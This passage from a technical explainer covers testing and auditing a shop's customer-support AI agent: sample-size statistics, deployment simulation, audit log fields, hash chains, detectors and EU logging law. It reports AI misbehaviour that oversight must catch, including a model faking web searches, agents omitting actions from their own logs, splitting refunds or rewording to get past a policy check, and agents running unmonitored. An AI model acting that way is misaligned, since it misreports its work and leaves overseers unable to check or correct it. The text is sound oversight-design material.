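| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than the figure in the table, but the clean result can't establish that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight widely used safety suites on this basis. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so none could rule out a rate of one in a thousand at this level of confidence.

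The trials also have to be independent, and reruns of one test are not independent samples of the shop's customers. Fifty clean reruns show that the agent is consistent in that conversation. A standard correction that Kaur recommends for groups of similar trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If the shop reruns 45 hidden tests 50 times each, it has 2,250 trials. With $\rho=0.5$, they are worth about 88 independent ones, and the plausible rate rises from 0.13 to about 3.4 per cent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, because the correction was not designed for counts of zero.

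Kaur also calculates how much finding no violations should change beliefs about an agent. Suppose a sceptic thinks an agent's violation rate is $p$, its developer thinks it is half that, and 520 trials find no violations. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the result cuts the odds that the sceptic is right by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the factor is only 1.3. When violations are this rare, observing a single one changes the odds more than finding none in all 520 trials.

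Searching for failures can be more efficient than sampling. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Passive testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, at a rate of one in a thousand. If the team succeeds against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence.

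A tester can learn the first of those percentages only by trying the attack on an agent with a known fault, and TDAD's broken prompts could be used for this. Estimating the second percentage requires a sound agent and is harder. A hundred messages in one campaign count as one trial, because each message depends on the reply to the previous one.

### Replaying real conversations

A test with no violations, no matter how many trials it includes, does not put an upper limit on the violation rate in real use unless the test cases resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation method, which takes its test cases from real use. The developer samples recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply.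 Automated graders search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate the rate of each known kind. After release, the same graders score real traffic, so anyone with the data can check how accurate the estimated rates were.

The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and compared it with two rival forecasts. One used "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other assumed that nothing would change.

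| Task | Deployment simulation | Rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a rate would rise or fall, where it changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%), Challenging Prompts |
| The same, for changes of any size | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27, Challenging Prompts |
| Come closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9, Challenging Prompts |
| Come closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20, no change |

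The 92 per cent is a real but small success, since it covers only disallowed content, such as hate or violence, over three launches. Three of the rival's six mistakes concerned extremism, where its prompts had drawn no unsafe reply from any model and so could not show a change. Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change, because many rates hardly moved. For the rates that changed a lot, it was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

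The simulation's worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They had improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results.

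An agent with tools is harder to replay, because an untested agent can't be allowed to pay real refunds. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools' replies, and tested this on its employees' coding sessions. A third model tried to pick the real session from each pair. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. After the simulator received more material, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The added material included the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The shop's order records contain most of the equivalent material.

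Replayed conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. A detector labelled 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

For the shop, deployment simulation would estimate the rate its graders would find in real conversations, which was 5 per cent in the earlier example. This rate includes the effects of overfitting and of any distribution shift the graders can detect. Finding the other 7 points of the true rate would require people who know the purpose of the rules to read a sample of the simulated replies. The method replaces only one reply in a conversation that the old agent conducted, so it may miss faults that the new agent would build up over 80 messages. It is also poor at detecting very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations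 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

The replays use personal data, which raises a separate privacy question. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to improve its models. The shop's customers wrote to get help with an order, so the shop should check that they would accept having their messages used to test a new agent.

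### Tests built from incidents

Like the Challenging Prompts, tests made from past failures are a poor guide to how often an agent will fail. They are a distorted sample, partly in a way that makes any new version look better than it is. Suppose the shop collects 100 conversations in which its agent broke a rule, all in situations where it breaks that rule a tenth of the time. If the shop reruns the unchanged agent on them, it will break the rule in about ten. An engineer who had edited the prompt in the meantime would think the edit had fixed 90 per cent of the failures. The shop can avoid this mistake by running the old and new agents on the same incidents, several times each.

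Used that way, incident tests are valuable, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, because they come from real conditions and include things no test author had imagined. But they measure none of the four rates, and tuning on them turns them into visible tests. The shop can reserve some incidents for the hidden set, as long as it keeps all the conversations from one incident on the same side of the split. Otherwise the hidden set will contain close copies of the visible tests.

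### Outside evaluators

Only a company that has real conversations can easily replay them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked whether outsiders could use public data instead. They used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

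The WildChat estimates were off by about threefold on average, and 95 per cent were within elevenfold of the real rates. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll also repeated the grading without the models' private reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. The average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but estimates of how often a model concealed its uncertainty became about three times worse.

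The estimates were least accurate for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. It is also public, so a developer could train on it, and it would then no longer be held out.

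Kaur wants independent bodies to keep held-out tests under controlled access, which would also remove the developer's conflict of interest. Such a body could write its own impostors for the shop and interpret the rules itself, avoiding the shared misunderstandings possible in TDAD. But to replay what the agent does with accounts and refunds, it would need the shop's conversations and a record of every tool call and reply.

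## Audit logs

An audit log is a record of an agent's actions that the operator keeps so that others can check them later. An outside evaluator would need one to replay the agent's work, and the shop needs one too. If a customer complains on Friday that Tuesday's refund went to the wrong card, the shop may be able to find out why from the log, but not from its test results.

### What an entry contains

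Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the authority delegated, the context, and the evidence of where it came from. A log entry needs much the same information. Suppose the shop's support agent passes a £140 refund to a refund agent. The entry might look like this (the details are invented):

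| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and time | Conversation 7731, step 6, 4 December, 14:07:32 |
| Agent | Refund agent 2.3, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Request | Customer 2044, who passed the identity check at 14:03, wants her money back for a faulty coffee machine |
| Delegation | From the support agent, for order 6120 only |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £100 alone, larger ones with approval |
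| Rule version | Refund rule, version 4, in force since 1 December |
| Tool call | Process refund, order 6120, £140, to the original card |
| Approval | Number A-318, from a named manager at 14:06, for order 6120 and £140 |
| Result | Paid, payment reference P-9087 |

Each field records information that an auditor may need later. For example, if the shop lowered its limit for unapproved refunds from £150 to £100 on 1 December, an unapproved refund of £140 complied with the rule in November but broke it in December, so the auditor needs to know which version of the rule applied.

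A program that checks a log against a rule can reach three verdicts: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the program can only reach the third verdict, however many events the log holds. For example, without the approval field, the program can't tell whether the shop's agent kept the £100 rule, even from a log of a million refunds.

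The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the check. Similarly, three refunds of £80 look ordinary if the log omits the agent's first attempt to pay £240.

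Approvals need particular care because the agent may be the one recording them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The company's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment through a separate authorisation server, which has no record of that approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even though the agent's own log contains a confirmation. For the same reason, an approval number that an agent records for an order, such as A-318, is good evidence only if it also appears in the managers' system with the same order and amount. Even then, the record can't show whether the manager understood the request.

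### How much the log captures

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether a log can support an audit. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant actions in the log}}{\text{relevant actions that took place}}$$

Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the log preserves, averaged over the actions it contains. Suppose the shop's agent takes 200 relevant actions in a day and the log has 190 of them. Coverage is 95 per cent. Each action needs five fields, and 100 entries have all five, but the other 90 record only the tool's name and the time. Fidelity is then

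$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.4}{190} \approx 72\%$$

The shop needs to measure both coverage and fidelity. A log that records only "refund tool called" each time has perfect coverage, but nobody could use it to find out who received how much. Fidelity counts every field equally, so an entry that omits only the amount scores 80 per cent, even though it can't show whether the refund needed approval. The shop should therefore also count how many of its rules it can check from the log, another measure in *Auditable Agents*.

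The harness can write such entries when it checks each tool call. Nian and colleagues tested their own tool, Aegis, which intercepts calls, applies rules and writes a signed log. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible because a model takes seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. Aegis recorded which component made each call but not always the full chain of delegation, so the "Delegation" line in the shop's entry might be incomplete. The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

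The shop can calculate fidelity from the log alone if it knows which fields each action needs, but not coverage, because the ten missed actions aren't in the log.

### How to detect altered entries

An employee who made a mistake, or an intruder, may want to change the log afterwards. Two standard techniques make such changes detectable.

1. A hash function turns any text into a short code, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that shares it.
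2. When the log software writes entry 41, it includes the hash of entry 40. Entry 40 already includes the hash of entry 39, and so on back to the start. This is a hash chain.
3. Suppose an employee changes entry 40 from a £400 refund to a £40 one. The hash of entry 40 is now different and no longer matches the copy in entry 41.
4. The employee could hide this by recalculating the hashes in entry 41 and every later entry. To prevent that, the shop sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant, every hour. A rebuilt chain won't match the accountant's copies.
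5. The software also signs each entry. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't forge an entry.

Nian and colleagues rank logs from lowest to highest protection as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They have no separate level for a hash that an outsider holds. This omission matters because the shop has the secret key and could rewrite its whole log and sign it again. Signing an old log also helps little, since the signature can reveal only changes made after the signing.

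Checking a long chain means recalculating every hash in it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses a tree to log the actions of agents that run on people's own computers. The software combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The system protects the log against the agent but not against someone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the tree.

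### Why an intact log may be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues show that the shop's signed log can't prove that its agent never paid a refund above £100 without approval, however well the shop protects the log.

An audit log can't show that an agent kept a rule if the agent can leave actions out of the log. For example, an agent that needs approval for large refunds might pay two in March, both with approval, and log both. If it also paid a third without approval and didn't log it, the log would be identical. An auditor who reads only that log can't conclude either that the agent kept the rule or that it broke it.

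Hash chains, signatures and outside copies of the hashes cover only the entries that the log contains, so they don't reveal when an entry was never written. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

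The proof assumes that the party under audit may leave actions out but never invents any, and that outside record-keepers are accurate. Under those assumptions, a claim that the agent broke no rule needs evidence that would have revealed any violation. The usual source is a record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write or change. The shop has several:

| Rule | Independent records | What they can't settle |
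|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before changing an account | The database's own list of changes and the identity service's results | Whether the person who passed the check was really the customer |
| Never reveal another customer's data | The mail and chat servers' copies of everything sent | Whether a particular sentence gives something away |
| Get approval for refunds above £100 | The payment provider's statement and the managers' approval system | Whether the manager read the request |

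The auditor checks that every payment on the provider's statement has a log entry, to test whether the log is complete, and that every refund in the log appears on the statement, to test whether the refund happened. This comparison also gives the shop an estimate of its coverage rate.

Proving a violation takes much less evidence than proving compliance. If the provider's statement shows one £400 refund by the agent, and the complete approval records contain no approval for it, the claim that every large refund was approved is false, even if other evidence is missing. To support that claim, the auditor has to match every large refund in the period to an approval.

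Audits will leave some cases undecided. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a mail server recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log listed only three. A person might have used the same account, so the auditor couldn't attribute the fourth email to the agent. The shop can avoid this problem by giving its agent its own account with the payment provider. In another example, the server that held the approvals had lost its log for the relevant hour. Zhao and colleagues record that case as undecidable rather than as a violation, and treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. That is fair to the agent, but it means a careless operator might avoid a violation verdict by losing records, so the shop should count the undecidable cases and explain each one.

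An independent record also has to cover every way an action can happen. The payment provider's statement doesn't include store credit, so an agent that can issue credit could break the purpose of the refund rule without the statement showing it. OpenAI reported a similar gap in October 2026, when it said that some workloads launched by its agents had run unmonitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

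Zhao and colleagues' argument is sound within its assumptions, but their method is untested. Their worked example uses invented records. They suggest testing the method by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting the correct verdicts. Compliance with privacy rules would still be hard to judge even with perfect records, because a program can check whether a refund has an approval number but can't reliably decide whether a reply hints at a wife's parcel.

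### What logs add to testing

Logs record how the shop's agent behaves with real customers, which tests can only imitate. If people who understand the rules read 1,000 logged conversations, picked at random, and find violations in 120, the violation rate in real use is about 12 per cent, give or take 2 points. This directly estimates $c$, the rate the shop cares about most. The logs also show how common each kind of conversation is, so the shop would learn that a fifth are long and could add long ones to its test suite.

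The log needs to include conversations in which the agent made no tool calls. Needless refusals usually involve none, so a log of tool calls alone would show the shop every bad refund but miss most of the customers it had wrongly turned away.

When a program can check a rule, the shop can check every conversation in the log instead of a sample, as it can with the temporal-logic formula for its identity rule. It can also try out a new rule on old records, for instance by counting how many of last year's refunds would have needed a manager under a monthly limit. This count is an easy way to estimate whether the managers could cope, but only a rough one, because the agent and the customers might behave differently under the new rule.

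A detailed log also allows replay, as when OpenAI ran its new safeguards on past situations involving its long-running model. The log has to contain everything the agent read at each step, including the tools' replies, because replaying only the customer's messages would give the new agent different information. The shop can also turn incidents into tests, provided it doesn't use the results to estimate how often the agent fails.

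### Finding rare violations

People can't read every entry in a large log, so operators use detectors, often language models, to choose which ones people see. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions and 100 of them break a rule. A detector catches 90 per cent of violations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. It flags

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 90 + 9{,}999 = 10{,}089$$

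actions, of which 90 are real violations. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. At three minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 500 hours, or roughly three months of one person's full-time work, and ten violations still go unnoticed.

A detector with these error rates would work well at the shop, where 12 per cent of conversations contain a violation. It would flag about 117 conversations in every 1,000, and 108 of those flags would be correct. As agents get safer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and people who see hundreds of harmless cases in a row may stop reading carefully, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

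The company has several ways to improve the review:

| Change | Actions flagged | Real violations among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Catch every violation | 10,099 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Cut false alarms to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Pass flags to a second, independent detector with the same error rates | 181 | 81 | 45% |

Cutting false alarms reduces review work far more than raising recall does. A second detector cuts the number of flagged cases to 181 but discards nine real violations. That figure assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and two language models may make the same ones. Checks in ordinary code help more where they apply, because a program that compares refunds with approvals raises false alarms only when the rule or the records are wrong. The company can then use the language model only for rules that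 depend on what the text means, such as the one on other customers' data.

Estimating how many violations the detector misses is harder. In the example, the ten missed violations are among nearly 990,000 actions that it didn't flag, so a random check of 1,000 of those has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A better method is to insert invented violations into a copy of the log and count how many the detector catches, much as TDAD tests its suite with deliberately broken prompts. The estimated share caught will be too high if the invented violations are more obvious than real ones.

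### The costs of keeping a log

A complete log copies much of the personal data that the privacy rules protect. AgentLeak lists logs as one of the channels through which agents can spread this data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need. They list possible remedies, such as redaction, encryption and selective recording, but don't establish which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

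The shop needs to keep only the amount, the approval and the customer's number to check the refund rule, but replaying the conversation requires nearly everything. It could keep the short records for years, restrict who can read the full text, and delete that text after a few months. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that an independent record hold only the fields the decision requires.

If the shop stores the text separately and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the text and the chain will still verify. Removing a whole entry would break the link to the next one. Short text, such as a postcode, needs extra protection, because anyone could hash every postcode in the country and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing, and deleting that number along with the text, prevents this.

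Audits find violations only after they happen. The shop may find within minutes that its agent gave a wife's new address to a caller, but it can't take the address back. Logging therefore can't replace a check that stops a forbidden tool call before it runs, though one program can do both, as Aegis does. Nian and colleagues define a measure of the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it. For a refund, the shop could shorten this time by comparing the log with the payment provider's data every hour instead of every month, which may be soon enough to stop a run of bad payments.

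Somebody also has to act on what is in the log. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a log can provide evidence for holding someone to account but doesn't do so by itself. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Traces for monitoring were clearly visible in 37, independent checking of results in 4, ways to recover from a mistake in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. The sample is not representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, so the counts don't measure how rare these safeguards are in practice. But they fit the common pattern of recording what an agent did without saying who will correct its mistakes. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer needs a reference number for the decision and a person with the power to reverse it.

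A log can also become less reliable if the shop uses it as a score. An agent trained to reduce the number of violations in its own log can improve its score by breaking fewer rules or by recording fewer of its actions, just as penalties on written reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Staff whose bonuses depend on the figure have the same incentive. Scoring the payment provider's records instead removes the reward for leaving entries out, but the agent could still learn to split refunds if the shop checks each payment separately. The shop should therefore keep one set of records or checks out of training and periodically compare it with the set used for scoring.

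### Logging law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to technically allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and help the organisations using it to monitor its operation.

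Article 12 gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record at least:

- when each use began and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Zhang adds that Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act partly because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

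| Applies from | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI embedded in products that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I |

The date for Annex III had been 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields. It describes the Annex I group as AI within products that EU safety law regulates.

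The shop's support agent probably falls outside both groups, since answering questions about parcels does not belong to any of those fields. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would probably be high-risk, because it would affect employment. As Zhao and colleagues note, the classification depends on the use or the product, so the same model could be subject to Article 12 in one use and not in another.

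Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would show whether an agent followed a particular rule, or require anyone other than the operator to write them. Two standards on logging, one international and one European, were nearly finished in September 2026 and may add detail. Until then, a company could meet the wording of Article 12 with a log written by its agent's own harness and still be unable to prove that the agent broke no rules.
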